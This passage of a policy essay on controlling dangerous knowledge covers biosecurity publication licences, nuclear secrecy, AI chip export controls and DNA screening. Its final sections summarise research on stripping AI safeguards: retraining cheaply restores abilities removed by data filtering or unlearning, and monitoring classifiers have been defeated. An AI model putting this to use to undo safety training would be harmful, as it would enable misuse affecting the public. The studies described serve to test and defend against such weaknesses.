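In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling, holding that the lower court should not have heard the case. The centre had received the licence it asked for, so it had nothing to complain of. The judges did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government could demand a licence. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist interviewed in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), said most people thought the old rules still applied. He said a researcher who wanted a ruling on them would have to go to court before applying for a licence or after being refused one.

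The 2013 test of basic research is hard for biologists to meet. Fouchier sometimes called his work fundamental and sometimes said that it would help with vaccines and surveillance. Van der Bruggen wondered whether fundamental research still exists in the life sciences, since scientists think about applications from the start. If any useful purpose rules out the exemption, very little biology qualifies. Fouchier estimated that hundreds of papers a year on listed pathogens would then need permits. The ruling did not cover H7N9, a new flu strain on which he planned similar experiments, because it was not on the list.

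The licence did little for security. Fouchier had already presented the main result in Malta, and the American board had reviewed the details. The government approved the paper within weeks of demanding a licence. The European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015) complained that Kawaoka's paper appeared on 2 May and Fouchier's only on 22 June. The government granted the licence before either date, so ordinary editorial work must account for some of the gap.

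### A private invention that became secret

The "born secret" rule worked better when the government applied it to an invention than when it applied it to a magazine. Silex Systems, an Australian company, developed a way to enrich uranium with lasers. The United States and Australia signed an agreement on the technology in 1999, and in 2001 the US Department of Energy classified information about the process, although a private company had created it. The company presumably had little reason to object, since it wanted to license the process and keep competitors out. Work on the process moved to the United States and led to the laser plant that regulators licensed in 2012.

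Here the government dealt with a few firms that held the knowledge in guarded buildings and could lose their business if they leaked it. It did not have to persuade anyone not to publish. But the secrecy covers only one company's process. Iran and South Korea each ran their own laser enrichment experiments without declaring them to the IAEA at the time.

### Routine controls on universities

Most control of knowledge never involves a court case. In the United States, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country, even through conversation or by letting them look at equipment, counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A laboratory may therefore need a licence before a foreign researcher can join a project that an American colleague may join freely. Published information and fundamental research are exempt, so most university work is not covered.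 Roth's work was covered because his contract restricted both the results and the staff.

Some governments use visa rules to screen foreign students and researchers before they arrive. Since 2007 the United Kingdom has required postgraduate students from many countries to get a certificate before studying certain sensitive subjects, and in 2021 it extended the scheme to researchers. Citizens of the EU, the United States and several other allies are exempt. In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military modernisation. That September the State Department said it had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the order.

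This kind of screening keeps named people out of particular laboratories. But it judges applicants by country and past employer, so it is open to the complaint Shariati made about a ban on training. A visa officer can't know which of a thousand students would have passed on something useful, and a refused student may study the same subject elsewhere.

In 2021 the EU replaced its 2009 regulation with Regulation 2021/821, which keeps the exemptions for public information and basic research. It also requires a licence for technical assistance connected with listed items if the person giving it knows, or has been told by the authorities, that it may serve a weapons programme. The same month the regulation took effect, the European Commission published guidance recommending that research organisations appoint someone responsible for export controls, screen projects and partners, train staff and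 keep records. The guidance is not binding, but universities that follow it would have the kind of arrangement that produced the warnings to Roth.

The number of licences or prosecutions would be a poor measure of how well these controls work, because it reflects only the researchers who thought to apply and the conversations that left a trace. A low number of cases could mean that people obey the rules or that nobody notices when they don't. The Australia Group's members compare cases, and Brockmann considers the presentations on detection and prosecution at their enforcement meeting particularly valuable. He also points out that controls on a new technology are hard to write while the characteristics that would define it on a list are still changing.

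### Why some controls held

*Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) argues that any export control system assumes a government can define the item, knows whom to keep it from, and can control its transfer. The cases can be sorted quite clearly by which of these assumptions held.

| Case | Could officials define it? | Did they know from whom to keep it? | Could they stop the transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
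| The Progressive | Poorly: secret concepts mixed with public ones | Any government seeking the bomb | One magazine, but not the other newspapers |
| Encryption | By function, though other tools could do the same job | Any foreigner | Not once somebody had posted the code |
| Roth | Yes: the contract and document markings defined it | Named students, and anyone in China | Partly: colleagues objected, and prosecutors had evidence afterwards |
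| H5N1 paper | By pathogen, with a disputed exemption | Unknown terrorists or rogue scientists | They delayed one version of a result already announced |
| Laser enrichment | Yes: one company's process | Anyone without clearance | Yes, while few people had it |

Even the contract did not stop Roth from passing on controlled data. But it gave the government a way to punish him, and it gave his colleagues a reason to object while the project was still running. The company and the university carried out the controls day to day because each had something to lose.

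Both attempts to stop publication also came late, when the work was finished and its author wanted readers. Anyone who already had the information could release it, and the dispute gave them a reason to. Encryption controls had a further weakness, since ordinary businesses needed encryption and foreign programmers could write it. In these cases, how many people had the knowledge and how many of them wanted to share it seems to have mattered more than how dangerous it was.

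### The argument for tighter control, and its price

Supporters of stricter rules can accept all of this and still argue that delay is worth having. Evans lists delay and added cost among the accepted purposes of export controls. Warren made the same point in 1979, writing that "time itself may be very important" and citing Germany's failure to field its V-1 and V-2 weapons early enough to change the war. A state programme with trained staff, like Iraq's chemists, may also be missing only one idea. Warren's example was a French team in the 1930s that left an elementary step out of its equation for the nuclear chain reaction, an oversight that went unnoticed for about a year.

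The argument is strong when the information is still secret, but Warren compared the stakes and gave little weight to the chance that the injunction would work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an article would give some country a hydrogen bomb a year sooner, and that there is a 90% chance of somebody else publishing the same concepts within a few months. An injunction then has at best about a one in ten chance of preventing that gain, while the restriction on the press is certain. If only ten people know the concepts and none of them wants to talk, the same injunction might be nearly sure to succeed. A judge has to estimate that chance before deciding the case on the size of the danger.

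Controls on knowledge also suppress work that nobody ever sees. In the Bernstein case, one academic swore that the rules had led him to censor his own publications, and the government had put another programmer under criminal investigation for releasing encryption software online. The judges cited a National Research Council report in which software vendors said they avoided criticising the licensing system because they depended on the officials who ran it. Fouchier stopped discussing the disputed details of his work while he waited for a decision. These accounts come from people with a grievance, and nobody has measured how much research such rules prevented. Still, they explain how vague rules can do more harm than strict ones, since cautious scientists who can't tell what is forbidden also avoid work that is allowed.

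Van der Bruggen and several colleagues instead wanted funders to consider possible misuse before a project starts and to keep it under review, since results can surprise researchers, as Fouchier's did. Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity and had judged for himself that his project complied with it. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences therefore proposed a permanent, independent commission that scientists could consult at any stage. The Dutch government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying its export control and biosecurity offices already had the expertise.

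## Controlling physical inputs in AI: chips and synthetic DNA

Bernstein's encryption program was a file, so officials could not have contained it once somebody had posted it. A trained AI model is also a file, consisting mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training, and a copy works as well as the original. The chips used for training, however, are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship and supply with electricity. Several researchers have therefore proposed that governments control the chips, much as the consultants of 1946 wanted to control uranium.

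### The uranium analogy

Developers make an AI model by running algorithms over a large body of data, which takes computing power, or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) concluded that compute is the easiest of these inputs to govern, for four reasons. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that is hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, and very few companies can make them. The paper's 19 authors disagreed about which policies were desirable, but set out options such as an international register of chips and compulsory reports of large training runs. Five of them worked at OpenAI, which such rules would affect.

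In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would need a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned resale. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that chips were at their recorded locations and that discarded ones no longer worked. A chip could also check its own location and shut down in the wrong country, which uranium cannot do. The controls would mainly serve to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. Between great powers, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence, with each side able to sabotage the other's most threatening projects. They think China would track its own chips out of self-interest, as Russia tracks its fissile material.

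Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes adding a bargain like the NPT's, in which countries could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. The agency would judge countries by their conduct, which partly answers the fairness objection, though the states that make the chips would still decide who could join.

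Sastry and colleagues also examine the limits of the analogy. Training does not use up a chip, so a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. The enriched uranium corresponds to the trained model, but the comparison fails because a model can be copied. A state that gives away enriched uranium has less of it, and the recipient can use it only once, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights still has them, and so does everyone who downloads them, including people who could never have bought the chips. Published weights are closer to the finished product than published bomb designs were, because readers of the designs still needed the material.

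### Chips and the six conditions

Of the six conditions that made uranium controllable, the one chips meet best is having few suppliers. According to figures collected by Sastry and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the American company Nvidia designed over 90% of the processors that data centres used for AI. By contrast, each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips are about as clear a physical chokepoint (a necessary material input that few suppliers can provide) as exists in any industry.

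A company that rents out computing power can also cut off a customer in the middle of a job, whereas a supplier cannot recall uranium it has delivered. A company that sells a chip loses this power unless the chip contains a lock.

Counting chips is easier than finding out what they have been used for. Satellites can spot most large data centres, although an owner might put one underground or inside another industrial site. Chips emit no radiation that a border post could detect. The accounting that works for uranium would not show how chips had been used, because a data centre contains the same chips whether it has trained a forbidden model or recommended videos. Inspectors would need the operator's records, or some technical way to check the work without exposing customers' data.

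Whether chips are a necessary input depends on what governments want to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests, so a developer that wants the best general model needs many chips. Some dangerous capabilities may need far fewer. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations to train, about a two-hundredth as many as GPT-4. The US government recognised this in 2023, when it set the compute threshold for reporting models trained on biological sequences a thousand times lower than the general one.

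Chips also have partial substitutes. A developer can use a larger number of weaker chips, buy from a new supplier, or find a better algorithm. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, thinks controls on chips alone would not be enough to halt it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in which about half of the innovations took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. But other ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones, so a researcher at the frontier eventually needs more compute and becomes easier to detect.

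The last condition is that civilian users can bear the burden of controls. Fewer than 1 in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 were AI chips for data centres, so controls on them would not affect phones, cars or ordinary computers. But the few firms affected are among the richest in the world and have customers in almost every industry. Commercial objections have repeatedly influenced US chip policy.

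### American controls from 2022 to the rule on weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The aim, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), was to limit the compute that companies based in China could get for developing and running frontier models, for military and civilian purposes. A control list has to set limits somewhere, and manufacturers can design products that fall just below them. Nvidia did this with slower versions of its chips. When BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new ones.

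In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers, with different chip licensing terms for each. For the first time, it also listed the weights (trained parameters) of some AI models as controlled technology. The entry covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

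This repeats the supplier regimes' exemption for information in the public domain. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control. That was reasonable, since little is gained by guarding a model when a better one is free to download, but it let the least cautious developer set the limit for everyone.

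Industry and several allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed most of it, including the entry on weights, in November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), BIS states that the old rule "has never been enforced". There is therefore no evidence of how an export control on weights would have worked.

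### Controlling the use of a chip that never moves

The November 2026 rule deals with a gap in the earlier controls. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in another country. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). The nuclear suppliers' first rules similarly did not cover advice given in person.

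Since 19 November, anyone supplying the listed chips anywhere in the world has needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is the maximum output of about 750 H100 chips, in one data centre or several linked ones. BIS said the rule brings remote access into line with the controls on shipments (BIS (2026)).

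Suppose an operator in Malaysia buys 2,000 such chips to serve local banks, and later rents 1,000 of them to a subsidiary of a Chinese firm. The operator now needs American permission even though the chips have not moved, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The original exporter is expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. The control therefore depends largely on knowing the customer, as the NSG's catch-all does. The American control exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Operators that already serve customers like this subsidiary have 90 days to obtain a licence.

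BIS now also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert them. Chips for American companies can qualify for an exemption. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted whether it already had that power, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about past deals contestable. There is no evidence yet of the rule's effects.

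### The H200 and two governments' permission

While it was closing that gap, the United States had opened another route to Chinese buyers. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), the H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products but about six times as powerful as the H20, which China had been able to buy. In January BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse applications and began reviewing them case by case.

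The terms listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) combined security with revenue. Sales to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers for domestic use. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, buyers had to follow screening procedures, and the government took a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country. Some officials hoped that access to an older chip would slow China's efforts to make its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

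The Chinese government apparently saw the same connection. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reported that Nvidia had delivered none, because the firms had held back after guidance from Beijing. Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts, without explaining why, that it was no longer shipping them (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

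According to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were then waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. For those chips, at least, the obstacle was Chinese industrial policy rather than the American licence. Governments that tried to buy centrifuge parts or chemical precursors, by contrast, wanted all they could get. A supplier has much less leverage over a buyer that is willing to accept shortages now in order to build its own industry. Iraq's attempts to make its own precursors after 1988 were a smaller example of the same response.

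### Smuggling

Unlicensed chips have also reached China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

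The width of the first range matters more than its midpoint, because nobody can judge how much the controls reduced China's compute without knowing which end is nearer the truth. At the low end, smuggling was a minor problem, but at the high end it supplied a large part of what Chinese developers needed. Prosecutions do not settle the question, because they reveal only the schemes that failed. The nuclear regimes have the same difficulty with hidden purchases, but they also have inspectors with the right to measure material inside the receiving state, which no inspector has for chips.

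Hendrycks and colleagues think more officers and more visits would deal with much of the problem. A licence already names the recipient, so an officer who visits and finds the chips missing has found a violation. This is plausible for countries that cooperate. But BIS has threatened measures, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion, which implies that it doesn't expect every country to cooperate.

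### What the controls appear to have changed

Chinese models trail American ones by less than one might expect if chips alone determined how good models are. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it had estimated that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the frontier by about three months. The two estimates measure different things, and both are based on test scores, which some developers optimise for.

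The seven-month lag can't simply be called the effect of the controls, because the estimate starts in 2023, after the first controls took effect, and so doesn't show whether the gap was wider or narrower before them. American firms also had more money, more experience with large models and an earlier start. Developers in Europe could buy Nvidia's chips freely and mostly trailed the leading Chinese firms, so access to chips is clearly not the only factor. Chinese developers could use chips bought before the rules, chips designed to fall below the limits, rented capacity abroad and smuggled chips. The lag therefore arose under controls that they could partly get around, and tighter controls might have produced a longer lag.

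Testimony provides a little evidence of the controls' effects. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. He had no obvious reason to flatter American policy, though a founder may also like to blame a gap on something outside his control. His complaint is consistent with the controls having reduced the compute available to him, which is the most direct effect they could have. Their effect on model quality also depends on everything else a developer does, including finding more efficient methods because chips are scarce.

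The controls have also encouraged China to build a separate supply chain. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that this would be very hard but could eventually mean that chips no longer come from only a few suppliers, a condition on which all the other measures depend. Chinese chips remain behind Nvidia's. Beijing already wanted self-sufficiency before 2022, so nobody knows how fast the industry would have grown without the controls.

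### A threshold that loses its meaning

Even perfect controls on chips would become less effective over time, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year as algorithms improve. Uranium controls never had this problem, since physics fixes the critical mass. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024, with wide uncertainty, that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved roughly every eight months. Some later methods may have brought faster gains.

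The table starts with a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and assumes that this requirement falls either threefold or sixfold a year. It also gives the time 750 H100 chips, the threshold in the November rule, would take to train such a model. The calculation uses an H100's peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second and assumes, as Sastry and colleagues did in a cost estimate, that training achieves 30% of that speed.

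| Years from now | Operations needed, threefold fall | Time on 750 H100s | Operations needed, sixfold fall | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 14 years | 10²⁶ | 14 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 years | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 19 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 months | 4.6 × 10²³ | 24 days |

So a cluster that is useless today for training a model of this kind could do it in two or three years, without anyone breaking the rule. The projection is crude because it ignores limits on memory and networking and assumes that the improvements reach everyone, though companies keep many of their methods secret. The compute required also cannot keep falling at this pace forever. But even two years at this pace would cut the compute a developer needs by at least 89%.

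Regulators could lower the threshold each year. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who want the ability to stop large training runs, suggest that an expert panel adjust the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. This would keep the limit tied to capability, but each reduction would cover more people. A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs at least $100 million, so a limit at that level affects a few giant companies. A limit a hundred or a thousand times lower would cover universities and small firms, and the scheme would lose the light civilian burden that made it attractive. For that reason Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale compute alone, and accept that many capabilities, including risky ones, will eventually be achievable on uncontrolled chips.

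### The frontier and the number of copies

Defenders of chip controls reply that the best models will keep needing more compute, even as matching older ones takes less. Suppose, with invented growth rates, that leading developers use four times as much compute each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the leaders' effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If controls held a rival with equally good algorithms to a tenth of the leaders' compute, its effective compute would match what theirs was about 11 months earlier. If the rival started with a tenth of the leaders' compute and controls stopped that amount from growing, the lag would reach about two years and seven months after three years.

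On this view, controls on chips gain time. A tenfold advantage in hardware gives a lead of less than a year, and faster algorithmic progress shortens it further. Sastry and colleagues similarly describe the question as when people will get certain capabilities, not whether they will. They want whoever has the lead to use it to build defences against what will later be widely available. Whether a lead of some months justifies the controls depends on whether anyone does this.

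Chips also limit how many copies of a model a person can run. If one copy needs eight chips, 750 chips run about 90 copies, while a data centre with 100,000 chips runs 12,500. That matters for automated research, large hacking campaigns or a national economy that relies on AI workers. It matters very little to somebody who wants advice on growing a virus, because one copy can answer all their questions. Once the weights are public, running that copy takes a small fraction of the compute that training did. Chip controls are therefore better suited to competition between states than to the biological risk that the uplift trials were designed to measure, except before a sufficiently capable model can be downloaded.

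Belfield acknowledges that his proposals assume more compute will keep producing better models. He writes that they would be "much less motivating" if that stopped, or if developers learned to train across many small sites. The consultants of 1946 expected their uranium scheme to last a decade or two, but any particular compute threshold is likely to last only a few years.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

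For biological risks, the more relevant physical input may be DNA. Laboratories send a sequence electronically to companies that make the matching DNA. Someone who wanted to make a virus from its published genome would probably need to order DNA this way or have a machine that makes it. Before filling an order, a company can compare it with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check that the customer is a genuine researcher with a plausible use, and refuse if necessary.

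Screening synthetic DNA orders is an unusual kind of material control because whether the material is dangerous depends entirely on its sequence. A dangerous sequence may be freely available in a public database, and the screener checks for it when someone orders the physical DNA, so an exemption for public-domain information would make no sense.

Synthetic DNA meets the six conditions less well than chips do. Many firms in many countries sell it, benchtop machines let a laboratory make its own, and a natural sample can sometimes serve instead. Customers can also copy DNA after delivery, so there is no point in counting it. Screening puts little burden on civilian users, though, because software can clear nearly all orders and only a few need human review. The companies also started screening voluntarily, and in 2009 several of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium,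 whose members follow a common protocol.

Governments have mostly built on this voluntary practice. In 2024 the White House science office published a framework under which researchers spending federal money would have to buy from suppliers that screen. It did not cover privately funded purchases. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new text. British guidance of October 2024 asked suppliers, makers of benchtop machines and their customers to screen, but created no legal duty. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory. The act has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

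Tests suggest that voluntary screening has large gaps. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that nearly all of the several dozen suppliers they tried had filled test orders that good screening should have stopped. The suppliers had broken no law, and the laboratory trials showed that making a working virus takes much more than obtaining the DNA. In 2025 a team led by scientists at Microsoft reported that screening software also missed some dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. After its makers updated it, the software caught most of them.

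The first result is the more worrying, because it concerns companies that screened poorly or not at all, which better software would not fix. A buyer refused by nine suppliers needs only a tenth that will accept the order. Screening rules that cover only publicly funded purchases, or only one jurisdiction, therefore leave the kind of gap that the Australia Group was formed to close. Members of the supplier regimes also notify each other when they refuse a buyer, but companies rarely see one another's refusals, so a customer could try several suppliers without any of them noticing a pattern.

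## Restricting what AI models know: experiments on training and access

Unlike chip licences and DNA screening, three methods let developers directly restrict the information users can get from a model. Data filtering means leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Unlearning means training on everything and then trying to erase some of what the model has learned. Tiered access means keeping the knowledge in the model and deciding which customers may use it.

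A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, refuse requests and close accounts. It loses these controls when it releases an open-weight model, and anyone can then train the model further (fine-tuning). Researchers therefore test filtering and unlearning in two steps. They check whether the model has lost the unwanted ability without losing others, then retrain it on the missing subject to see how quickly the ability comes back.

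### Filtering a general language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Before training, they searched the documents for terms common in papers on dangerous biology. More than 90% contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The strictest filter discarded all the others, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a classifier, a program that sorts text, to keep harmless documents in a later stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

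The team tested the models with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. A model that always picks the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They saw no loss of ability outside biology in the filtered models.

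The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Safeguards added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much. But the computing for one such run costs only about $50, according to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can do 100 steps can almost certainly do thousands. They think the text will be harder to get than the computing time, because creating the WMDP questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000. If they are right, the strength of a filter depends mostly on how hard the missing material is to collect, so filtering is a much weaker barrier to someone who needs only published papers than to someone who needs unpublished results.

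Anthropic tried filtering out a broader category of information, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the model only as medium-sized. The model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly without filtering and 30.8% with it. Guessing gets 25%, so filtering cut the margin over chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Tests on harmless subjects showed no significant drop. The team did not retrain the filtered model, so how long the effect would last is unknown. The margin was also small even without filtering, which makes it hard to predict what the same filter would do to a much stronger model.

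The classifier that did best on artificial examples made the filter worse when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check, slightly raising the model's score on the dangerous questions. They suspect that the examples, which a language model had written, differed too much from real web pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so a model could still learn from the rest of a harmless article that contained a risky sentence. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. By one measure, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation.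 With document filtering, the figure was about a thirtieth. The token-filtered model lost a little ability in biology and none in more distant subjects.

The effect grew with model size in these experiments, which matters because a safeguard that worked only on small models would be of little use. But the largest model in any of these studies had 6.9 billion parameters and was weak even for its size.

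### Filtering a biology model

Some models learn from genetic sequences instead of text. Evo 2's developers trained it on 9 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). They published the weights for versions with 7 and 40 billion parameters. They left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi) out of the training data. When people asked Evo 2 for sequences of these viruses, it produced only random DNA (BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*).

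Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, retrained the smaller version on viral data and measured how well it ranked the effects of mutations in human viruses. On a scale where 0 means no relation to the laboratory results and 1 means perfect agreement, its score rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after the equivalent of about 29 hours of computing on a single chip. The new score was still low, but it was close to that of a model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. The filter had therefore removed a modest ability, and a small amount of retraining restored most of it.

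The retraining carried over better between closely related viruses. After training on an excluded virus's close relatives, the model handled that virus about as easily as ordinary DNA. After training on more distant relatives, it improved by about a fifth in one test and not noticeably in another. So a filter that leaves out one dangerous species achieves little if data on its relatives are easy to get.

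Nobody trained a version of Evo 2 with the viral data included, so these tests can't show exactly what the filter took away. Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at AISI, made this comparison for protein models. They trained pairs of models, with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Going from the smallest size to the largest improved the filtered models' predictions about viral proteins only 36% as much as it improved the unfiltered models' predictions. For other proteins the figure was 99%, so by this measure the filter was very selective.

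It was also cheap to undo. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the largest model's performance for less than $80 of computing time. The cost rose with the size of the model, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest it might become a real obstacle for much larger ones. If it rose in proportion to size, though, restoring a model a hundred times larger would still cost less than $8,000. These figures leave out the cost of finding the data, which is small here because most protein sequences are public.

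### Whether unlearning lasts

Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it to a finished model, whereas filtering requires deciding what is dangerous before training starts, and fixing a mistake can mean repeating the whole training run. But unlearning seems mostly to hide an ability without removing what underlies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that the effect of one leading method faded quickly when they retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. Their filtered models were unaffected. A business that retrains an open-weight model on its own documents could therefore remove this kind of safeguard by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a study of this problem, notes that researchers keep showing how fragile current methods are.

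The newest results suggest that the timing of the intervention matters more than its strength. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared four approaches, again with medicine as the unwanted subject. Their own method combines filtering with suppression during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that pushed the model to get worse at predicting some of the discarded medical documents. The table gives the results for their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters. The error columns show how much less accurate each version was than an unfiltered model, so a high number is good for medicine and bad for biology.

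| Method | Added error in medicine | Added error in biology | Retraining text needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering single tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Unlearning produced the largest error in medicine before retraining, but undoing it took only 50% more retraining than undoing filtering alone. Anyone who compared the methods only before retraining would have chosen the wrong safeguard. A developer's report that a model fails a test of dangerous knowledge therefore means little without a test of how much retraining restores that knowledge.

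Suppression during training held up twenty times as well as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with the size of the model. It is still weak, because 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the roughly 20 billion the model was trained on. By the end of the retraining, the model trained with suppression did no worse on medical questions than the model with token filtering. The result is better evidence that developers can improve on filtering than that they have a safeguard fit for release.

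### Selling one model on different terms

Companies that keep their weights private can leave knowledge in a model and restrict who can use it. By 2026 leading developers were selling the same model under different safeguards. The public version refuses advanced requests in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity. Customers whose identity and work the company has checked get a version that refuses less. Developers do this because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. Someone repairing a weakness in a program has to understand it as well as someone exploiting it.

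This resembles the black-box sale of an enrichment plant, with the advantage that a developer can withdraw access the day it learns something worrying about a customer. The weakness is that a company, like a licensing officer applying the catch-all control, has to judge what a customer intends, usually from an employer's name and a stated purpose. An honest researcher at an unknown institution may look worse on paper than a dishonest one at a famous university.

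Developers also run classifiers that monitor conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the company's classifier for nuclear topics flagged some harmless discussions of current events, but a further step that reviewed several flagged conversations together cleared them. The classifier also caught the company's own testers, who were posing as malicious customers and did not know that it was running. This is a fair test of whether the classifier detects suspicious conversations, though employees may not behave as a patient adversary would. People have repeatedly defeated every kind of safeguard described here.

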